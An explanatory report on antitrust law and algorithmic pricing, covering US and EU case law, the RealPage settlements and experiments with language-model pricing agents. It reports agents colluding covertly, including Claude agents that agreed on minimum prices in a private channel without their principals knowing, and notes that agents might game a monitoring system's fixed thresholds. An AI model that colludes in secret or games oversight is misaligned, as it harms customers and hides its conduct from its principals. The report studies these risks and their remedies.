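Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts read the three words together as requiring some form of agreement. They treat an agreement between competitors to fix prices as illegal *per se*, without asking what it did to the market. They judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

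If a petrol station raises its price on Monday and the station across the road follows on Tuesday, there is no agreement, because neither promised the other anything, even if both expected this to happen. A claimant who argues that parallel prices come from an agreement needs further evidence, known as *plus factors*. The Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a federal appeals ruling on hotel prices in Atlantic City, lists three: a motive to conspire, conduct against the firm's own interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances. The court accepted that the first two may prove little in a market with few sellers. Such sellers may keep prices up because they expect rivals to match any cut.

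Article 101 of the EU treaty forbids anticompetitive *concerted practices* as well as anticompetitive agreements. In 1972, the EU's Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as firms knowingly replacing the risks of competition with practical cooperation. This doesn't require a contract, but firms may still lawfully adapt intelligently to what their rivals do. In the *Wood Pulp* case of 1993, the court held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them. The UK's Competition Act has a prohibition similar to Article 101.

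When people form a cartel, using software to run it makes no legal difference. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with other sellers and writing code to carry out the plan. The UK's competition authority fined another poster seller, Trod, the following year. Trod and a rival had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had set their repricing software to follow the agreement.

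Separate agents that coordinate tacitly are at the other extreme. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, Judge Bea (2025) wrote for the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, that even consciously parallel conduct does not violate section 1. The Q-learning programs that Calvano and colleagues studied never exchanged messages, and most of the language-model sellers saw only each other's prices, so a claimant would struggle to find an agreement in either case.

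### When the agents agree and their principals don't know

Anthropic's Claude agents, which agreed on minimum prices in a private channel, are a harder case. Their messages would be strong evidence of a cartel if employees had written them. Under US law, a company can be liable when its employees break antitrust law in the course of their work, even if it told them not to. In 1972 the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of Hilton Hotels after a purchasing agent joined a boycott of suppliers, contrary to company policy. Courts have not settled whether to treat a program like that purchasing agent, or whether an exchange between two programs counts as the "meeting of minds" that an agreement requires.

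European law offers a clearer route to liability. In its 2023 guidelines, the European Commission compares a pricing algorithm to an employee or outside consultant working under the firm's direction, and says the firm remains liable for it. The Court of Justice set a narrower test for independent service providers in *VM Remonts* (2016). The firm is liable if it knew of the provider's anticompetitive aims and meant to contribute to them, or if it could reasonably have foreseen them and accepted the risk. Experiments have shown agents forming cartels within three rounds, so a firm that gives its agent a private channel to competitors would find it difficult to argue that a cartel was unforeseeable.

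### Two groups of hotels and one vendor

The *Gibson* and *Caesars* rulings concern the same family of pricing software, which Cendyn licenses to hotels. The software takes a hotel's prices and bookings, forecasts demand and recommends room rates, which the hotel can have uploaded automatically. Both groups of plaintiffs alleged that hotels accepted the recommendations 90% of the time, a figure they took from Cendyn.

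In *Gibson*, guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip first claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its advice. Lawyers call this a *hub-and-spoke* conspiracy, in which the vendor is the hub, the hotels are the spokes, and the agreement between the hotels is the rim. The trial court found no plausible agreement between the hotels, and the guests dropped this claim on appeal. They argued instead that the hotels' separate software licences had together raised prices.

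The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in August 2025. A licence requires the hotel to pay and Cendyn to supply the software, but it doesn't limit how the hotel competes for guests. Bea compared Cendyn to a market research firm. If several hotels learn from the same firm that their guests like to sleep late, they may all start selling late check-outs, but each still wants to win guests from the others.

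The comparison is weaker for software that learns how rivals respond. If a program learns that price cuts are unprofitable, it could make a hotel less willing to compete, whereas a report on sleeping habits would not. The American Antitrust Institute objected in *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* that the court had created a new category of agreements exempt from the rule of reason. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

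In *Caesars*, guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels also made a hub-and-spoke claim, but added an allegation that was missing from the Las Vegas case. They alleged that the software combined each hotel's current, confidential prices and occupancy with its competitors', and used the combined data to recommend rates to all of them. They also alleged that each hotel knew this and knew that the others knew. The trial court dismissed the case, but the Third Circuit revived it on 29 July 2026.

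The court also relied on how casino-hotels make money. Suppose a hotel rents 80 of its 100 rooms at $150, and could rent 90 at $130. An ordinary hotel would lose $300 by cutting its price. But if the casino also makes $60 from each guest, ten more guests bring in another $600, and the casino-hotel gains $300. According to the complaint, the Atlantic City hotels rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. Collusion was the only explanation the judges could think of for keeping prices high while rooms stood empty.

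Another possible explanation, which the court described earlier in the opinion, is that each hotel expected its rivals to match a price cut. The business may also have changed. The court cites figures from New Jersey's casino regulator showing that rooms rose from about 11% of the industry's revenue in 2017 to 19% in 2019, while gambling fell from 72% to 55%. Higher room prices would also raise the rooms' share, so these figures don't settle the question. The alleged pooling of data is better evidence of an agreement, since a hotel has little reason to let competitors benefit from its confidential data unless it gets something in return.

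The hotels' ability to override the software did not matter to the court, because an agreement on prices is price fixing even if the firms sometimes depart from it. The guests also alleged that Cendyn scored hotels on how often they overrode its recommendations. But the ruling only lets the case continue. At this stage the court had to assume that the allegations were true, and it made no finding about how the software works.

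The ruling conflicts with *Gibson* less than suggested by *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter that describes it as a break from that case. In *Gibson*, the Las Vegas hotel guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had an agreement with each other, and they never alleged that Cendyn shared confidential data. The Ninth Circuit noted that such sharing might have changed its analysis. It also left open whether a firm restrains trade by handing a third party binding control over its prices. Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), sees a consensus emerging among courts that claims of an agreement can go forward if the plaintiffs allege pooled confidential data, and otherwise fail.

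According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), US antitrust agencies have argued for a wider rule, under which competitors can break the law by accepting a vendor's invitation to act together, even without any direct agreement between them. The agencies also argue that using a shared algorithm to recommend starting prices can be illegal, even if the final prices differ.

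### The RealPage settlements

The US government sued RealPage, which sells rent-pricing software, in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. The government alleged that landlords had unlawfully agreed to share confidential data through the software and to use it to align their pricing. The parties proposed a settlement in November 2025, so no court has ruled on that theory.

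The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the terms. When RealPage's software recommends a rent, it may generally use only the landlord's own data and public information. RealPage may train its models on other landlords' confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from a current lease. The existing models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state, which is larger than the local markets where landlords compete. RealPage must also accept an outside monitor for three years.

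The settlement also requires the software's limits on price changes to be the same in both directions. Suppose a program can raise a $1,500 rent by up to 4% a week but lower it by only 1%. If demand rises one week and returns to its earlier level the next, the rent ends up at $1,544. If many landlords used such a program, their rents would drift up together.

Newsday reported that RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing under its settlement. Common Dreams quotes a critic who called the settlement a sham, arguing that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing. The critic is right that an agreement to fix prices is illegal whatever data the parties use, but an agreement is harder to show when they don't use confidential data.

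Renters brought their own class actions against RealPage and about 50 large landlords. A federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to an October 2026 filing described in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). Other cases continue. A group of states wants to pursue RealPage separately (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In the District of Columbia's case, a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

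### State and European rules on shared algorithms

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data, confidential or not, to influence a price. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and forbids coercing anyone to adopt its recommendations. The law also makes cases easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

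Two competitors that use the same language model to set prices might well be using a common pricing algorithm under this definition. They would violate AB 325 only if they had also conspired or one had coerced another, so the law does not forbid most tacit coordination.

Since December 2025, landlords in New York may not knowingly or recklessly set rents on the recommendation of software that collects and analyses rental data from several landlords. The law also covers public data, so it can apply to software that would comply with the federal settlement. RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law, arguing that it restricts free speech.

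In Europe, the closest precedent is the *Eturas* case of 2016, about Lithuanian travel agencies that shared a booking system. The system's administrator sent the agencies a message announcing a 3% cap on online discounts and changed the software to apply it. The Court of Justice held that a court could presume an agency had joined a concerted practice if it knew of the message, unless it had distanced itself, for example by objecting publicly. The Commission's 2023 guidelines add that competitors can exchange sensitive information unlawfully through a shared algorithm, without contacting each other.

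### Proposals to reach tacit coordination

None of these rules covers separate agents that keep prices high by watching each other. In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed banning pricing algorithms with certain properties, above all those that reward rivals for high prices and punish them for cuts. Investigators would read the code or feed the program test data and record its prices, and no one would have to prove an intention or an agreement. To decide which properties to ban, researchers would run many algorithms in simulated markets and look for properties that distinguish the ones that produce high prices.

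The main difficulty is telling punishment apart from competition. Tran and Yu calculated that a seller that cares only about current profit also lowers its price when a rival does. A ban broad enough to cover every such response would stop firms from matching a competitor's discount.

Another approach is to make firms audit their software or have it certified. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) against Willow Bridge, a landlord in the RealPage case, takes this approach. If Willow Bridge buys pricing software from a company other than RealPage, the vendor must certify that it meets the settlement's rules on data and price limits. Each year, a compliance officer must also audit the staff who manage pricing and at least 12 randomly chosen property employees. Neither the certification nor the audit tests whether the software sets competitive prices. The regret audit that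 Hartline and colleagues propose would test this, but it needs far more data.

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow would drop the focus on agreement and ask whether firms have together kept prices well above the competitive level. Buyers lose the same amount whether or not the firms agreed to raise prices, which is the best argument for judging the outcome. But a regulator would then have to know the competitive price. In the four-seller market described earlier, it is 1.33 if each unit costs 1.00 to make and about 1.53 if it costs 1.20. A regulator unsure of the cost could not tell whether a price of 1.50 was too high.

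Others would leave tacit coordination lawful. Donald Turner, who later led the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued in 1962 that there is no sensible remedy for it. A court can't order a manager to set prices without thinking about how rivals will react, since any competent manager does. If the court set the price itself, it would be regulating the industry. This argument is weaker when software sets prices, because a court could order a firm to change the program's inputs or objective without naming a price.

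### Who would be liable when one seller leads?

Lee points out that whether the law assigns liability by conduct matters in markets where the seller that raises the price profits less than the others. The market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers is a useful test of the proposals. The profits in the table are calculated as if each seller always charged its average price. Extra profit is the amount a seller earns above what it would earn under competition.

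| Seller | Price | Extra profit | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (leader) | 1.85 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| DeepSeek (follower) | 1.79 | 0.116 | 0.060 |

A ban on punishing price cuts probably wouldn't apply to either model, because threats don't seem to have kept their prices high. Forbidding sellers to hold a high price after being undercut would apply to the Gemini sellers, but also to a shop that declines to match a discount.

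Certification of the kind Willow Bridge accepted would clear all four sellers, because they saw only posted prices and their own results. A regret audit could be worse, because with a limit of 0.07 it would fail the Gemini sellers and pass the DeepSeek sellers, which gained more from the high prices. Firms would then have a stronger reason to choose the model that follows. A lower limit would fail both, but also more sellers that had merely priced badly.

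Basing liability on outcomes works better in this market. If each seller had to give up its extra profit, the follower would pay about a third more than the leader. But this penalty wouldn't affect the four GPT sellers in Lee's experiment, because their high prices earned them no extra profit. To penalize them, the regulator would have to base the penalty on what customers lost.

If a court found an agreement, the difference between leader and follower would matter much less, because each member of a price-fixing conspiracy in the United States is liable for three times the total harm, however little it gained. If tacit coordination stays lawful, courts don't have to divide blame, but customers in this market would keep paying about 1.82 instead of 1.33.

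### Hiring rules look for discrimination

Employers that agree to hold wages down break the same competition laws as sellers that fix prices. Applicant screening falls mostly under employment law. Under US civil rights law, an employer has to show that a selection method is related to the job only after someone has shown that it disproportionately excludes a protected group, so the employer doesn't have to show that a method works if it excludes all groups at the same rate.

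New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires a yearly independent audit for bias. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply, and a program picks 10% of each group at random. It selects 60 men and 40 women, so the audit finds no difference between their selection rates. The result is still empty, because the selection doesn't depend on who can do the job. Recent rules on automated hiring in Illinois and California are also aimed at discrimination.

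The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing the problem. It classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, and requires the provider to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in late 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

Much would depend on how providers measure accuracy. A program could be very accurate at scoring how well a letter fits the job advertisement, even after AI has made that fit useless as a sign of ability. Under a stricter reading, providers would compare scores with later job performance.

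These rules apply to the employer's software whether or not the applicant also uses an agent, and they do not regulate the applicant's agent. An applicant whose agent invents a degree may be liable for misrepresentation, but a polished letter with no false statements breaks no rule. EU data protection law also gives people a right to human review of many fully automated decisions. Such a review can correct a program's mistake, but a reviewer who has only the same AI-written letter may judge the applicant no better than the program did.

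## Which changes to agents or markets have reduced the problem in tests?

Fines, an extra seller and platform rules that reward price cuts have all reduced coordination in simulated markets. Telling agents not to collude has worked less well. It is less clear which remedies would still work when firms can profit from evading them.

Evasion is less of a concern with many empty outcomes, because nobody profits from them. Making agents state their role in every reply reduced echoing, and letting checking agents send complete logs ended blind approval. A firm would usually gain by adopting either fix.

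### A written ban, with and without fines

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared a written ban with a system of monitoring and fines, using the kind of market in which Lin and colleagues' agents had divided two products between them. Two firms choose how much of each product to make, and each product's price is 100 minus half the total quantity of that product. Each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the product that is cheaper for one firm is the more expensive one for the other. In the one-round Nash equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both prices are 63.33, and each firm earns 1,444 a round.

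The researchers paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with themselves and with each other. Each of the six pairings ran 15 times under each condition, which makes 90 runs per condition. Under the first, there were no rules. Under the second, the agents' instructions prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production, and warned that someone might be monitoring them. The third replaced this text with an outside enforcement system:

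1. **Detection.** An ordinary program, not a language model, checks the firms' public quantities. It looks for simultaneous changes, unusually similar quantities, products dominated by one firm, and firms that specialise in one product.
2. **Penalties.** The first response is a warning. If the pattern continues, the firm pays a fine of 35% of its profit for the round, rising to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, the system suspends the firm for several rounds.
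3. **Recovery.** Two rounds of improvement earn the firm a credit that lowers its fine.
4. **Notices.** Every round, each agent reads a notice with both firms' status and advice on how to recover.

A public rulebook, fixed before the run, lists every step the system can take.

The researchers scored each run from 0 to 4 based on how much more the firms specialised and dominated individual products than they would in the Nash equilibrium. A score of 4 counts as severe collusion.

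| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Firms' total profit per run | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The ban had almost no effect on average, and GPT-5 Mini agents divided the market more under it. Monitoring and fines lowered the average score in all six pairings. But the threat alone was rarely enough, since the system had to act in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines. The notices also told agents to diversify, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that of more specific advice.

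A fine deters a firm that cares only about profit if the size of the fine times the chance of paying it exceeds the gain from colluding. Suppose each firm makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other. Both prices rise to 70 and each firm earns 1,800, a gain of 356 a round. If the system fines the firm in half of all rounds, a fine of 35% of its earnings costs an average of 315 a round, which is less than the gain, so deterring the firm takes a larger fine, such as 75%, which costs an average of 675.

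However, the score measures market shares, not prices. The firms in Lin and colleagues' study often made about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. That would count as severe collusion, even though the price would be 57.50, lower than in the Nash equilibrium. The experiment therefore shows that fines can stop firms from dividing a market, but not that this lowers prices.

Firms could also raise prices without affecting the score. If both firms gradually cut output of each product by 18%, prices would reach 70 and each firm would earn 1,582 instead of 1,444. Their market shares would stay the same as in the Nash equilibrium, so the score would be 0. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds.

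### Damages and a third seller

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, did measure prices. The study put DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in Fish and colleagues' two-seller market and tried three remedies:

- **A warning.** The agents' instructions said that the market was monitored.
- **Damages.** Each seller built up a record of how much it had overcharged. Every round, the simulation multiplied this amount by a probability of detection, which rose with market prices, and subtracted the result from the seller's profit. A seller with an accumulated overcharge of 40 and a 5% chance of detection would lose 2.
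- **A third seller.** It charged random prices around 1.47, the competitive price with two sellers.

Each remedy was tested seven times with each version of Fish and colleagues' instructions. The table shows the average price the language models set over the last 50 rounds.

| Remedy | Warned about profitability | Reminded about undercutting | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
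| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Damages | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Third seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 |

The warning removed more than half of the overcharge with the first set of instructions, so it worked better here than the written ban did in the other study. The reason is uncertain because the two experiments used different models and kinds of market, and seven runs is a small sample. A firm that profits from high prices could also leave the warning out, and the company that supplies its pricing software may not object. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) points out that vendors can benefit from steering clients away from price wars, because profitable clients keep their subscriptions.

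Damages brought prices close to the competitive level, although nobody told the agents about them. The agents saw only that their profits were lower, and Garra found no clear sign in their plans that they had worked out why. Real damages would give an agent much less to learn from because they usually arrive years later, if at all, whereas the simulation deducted a small expected amount every round. As with the regret audit, sellers could also avoid damages by overstating their costs.

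Adding a third seller had the largest effect, partly because another competitor lowers prices even when nobody has been coordinating. It is also the most expensive remedy, since somebody has to supply the product. The existing sellers can't evade it by changing their instructions, but they could buy the new seller or wait for it to join them. A real entrant would want to make a profit, so it might learn to keep its own price high.

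### Platforms that reward price cuts

An online marketplace can influence prices by deciding which sellers its customers see. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied two rules for choosing which sellers to show, using both theory and tests with Q-learning sellers.

The simple rule shows customers only the cheapest sellers. If sellers compete for a place, they cut their prices to cost. If they are patient enough to collude, they can share the places, so prices fall only a little and customers have less choice. In the two-seller market used above, showing every customer only the cheaper product lowered prices by 7%, but customers' surplus also fell by about 7%. When the products were closer substitutes, customers lost less by having only one to choose from, and their surplus rose by 35%.

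The second rule also rewards a seller for past price cuts. The seller that wins the place keeps it in the next round unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin, such as 0.30, which makes a price cut much harder to punish. Suppose the platform shows only one seller at a time, and two colluding sellers take turns at the most profitable price of 1.80, each earning an average of 0.276 a round. One of them could instead undercut the other to win the place, then charge 1.30. A rival would have to sell below its cost of 1.00 to take the place back, so the first seller would earn 0.283 in every later round. Undercutting is therefore more profitable than colluding, however patient the sellers are.

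In the simulations, this rule lowered prices by up to 18% and raised customers' surplus by 25%, or by 75% with closer substitutes. The gains depended on how the programs learned. When the platform applied the rule to 70% of customers, it benefited customers overall in 68% of the combinations of learning and exploration settings, compared with 13% for the simple rule.

In theory, the rule should work when it applies to every customer, but in tests prices rose again. The seller without the place sold nothing over a wide range of prices, so its program could not learn whether to raise or lower its price. Johnson and colleagues also discuss giving all future customers to whichever seller is cheapest in the first round, which in theory pushes prices down to cost. But simple learning programs might start with high prices and keep the market there.

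Language models could fail in a different way. The DeepSeek sellers in Lee's experiment lowered prices by undercutting each other one cent at a time. With a margin of 0.30, a one-cent cut would win none of the customers who see only one seller, so the rule could remove the reward for the small cuts that were lowering prices. A model that understood the rule might make a larger cut, but the simulations of this rule did not include language models.

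Two other projects, *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (2022) and *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022), use a program to search for a good display rule. Both test the rules on Q-learning sellers, so the winning rule may depend on behavior specific to Q-learning.

Sellers could evade a rule based on posted prices by moving part of the price into delivery charges. A platform that takes a commission may also have little reason to enforce the rule, because it earns less when prices fall. Johnson and colleagues calculate that, in the main two-seller market, the second rule would pay for itself only if each 1% increase in customers' surplus attracted 2% more customers. If the products were closer substitutes, 0.3% would be enough.

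### Limiting price changes

Slowing sellers down is unlikely to weaken the threat of retaliation enough to stop coordination, because firms are far more patient than coordination requires. In the four-seller market, at an interest rate of 10% a year, a round would have to last about six years before impatience alone made the monopoly price collapse.

Germany provides a field test of a different limit. Since 1 April 2026, petrol stations may raise prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time. Stations had previously changed prices up to 22 times a day on average, according to the German government's notice *Fuel tax and petrol station regulations*. The government introduced the rule after the Iran war pushed up fuel prices, and applied it to all stations, whether or not they use pricing software.

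The first evaluation of the rule, *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (2026) from the research institute ZEW, found that petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, while diesel margins did not change significantly. For comparison, the average margin in Assad and colleagues' data from 2016 to 2018 was 8.3 cents. The evaluation covers only the rule's first weeks, during an energy crisis, so the long-run effect could differ. But ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) reports that by September the hoped-for lower prices had not appeared, and the upper house of parliament was due to discuss the rule.

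A station may start with a high price at noon and cut it later because it can't correct a price that is too low until the next day. A common time for increases also removes the risk of being the first to raise prices. A limit on price cuts would be even worse for customers because it would protect sellers from being undercut.

Some stations also ignored the rule. Newswav's *Nearly one in five German petrol stations breached new pricing rule* reports an analysis that found about 17,000 price increases outside the permitted time in under six weeks. These violations were easy to spot because stations have to report every price change. A limit on online sellers would be harder to enforce if they could offer the same product under several names.

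### Hiding information from sellers

Hiding rivals' prices had a clearer effect, lowering language models' prices in both Bichler and colleagues' and Keppo and colleagues' experiments. But customers need to see prices too. If every customer in the two-seller market saw only one seller's offer, neither seller could lose customers to the other, and each seller's most profitable price would be 1.80, compared with 1.47 when customers can compare both. Even without any coordination, prices would be almost as high as under a monopoly.

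A platform could show prices only to customers, but a seller could pose as a customer or have an AI agent request quotes continuously. If sellers really can't see their rivals' prices, they may misjudge demand and charge too much by accident, as Baek and co-authors showed.

Showing sellers who holds the protected place under the second steering rule can help them compete. When Johnson and colleagues gave the Q-learning programs this information, customers' surplus was as much as 50% higher than with no rule, compared with 25% when the programs lacked it. A platform that uses such a rule should therefore explain it to sellers and show them who holds the place.

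### Mediating the choice of agent

In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz propose a *mediator*, which could be the platform, to influence principals' choice of agents before the agents meet. The mediator can restrict the available models, pay principals to choose certain ones, or choose a model for each side and reward the principals if both accept.

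In one example, two principals each choose a strong or a cheap model for a negotiation. The second can also add a tool that looks up market prices and helps it win a larger share. Without a mediator, both choose the cheap model, the second adds the tool, and each earns 3.90. If a mediator bans the tool, they earn 4.62 and 3.85, which raises their total from 7.80 to 8.47.

But the second principal is slightly worse off, so it would refuse the ban if mediation were voluntary. It would also gain 0.05 by secretly using the tool. The first principal gains 0.72, so it could compensate the second and still come out ahead. Even then, the mediator would have to check which tools the agents used.

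Nobody has tested the proposed mediator with live agents. Madmon and Tennenholtz used existing data on bargaining between 13 older language models to calculate which models principals would choose. Restricting both sides to certain Gemini models raised their combined payoff by 11%. Recommending a pair of models, and giving vouchers to principals who followed the recommendation, raised it by 30%. The vouchers cost about a tenth of the original payoff. These results depend on the exact list of models. Allowing one more Gemini model under the restriction created a second equilibrium that was worse than having no mediator.

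The mediator also has to consider the right people's interests. If it chose pricing agents for the four sellers in Lee's experiment and considered only the sellers' profits, it would choose two Gemini and two Claude agents, the most profitable combination Lee tested. The sellers would have no reason to evade this mediation, but it would come at their customers' expense.
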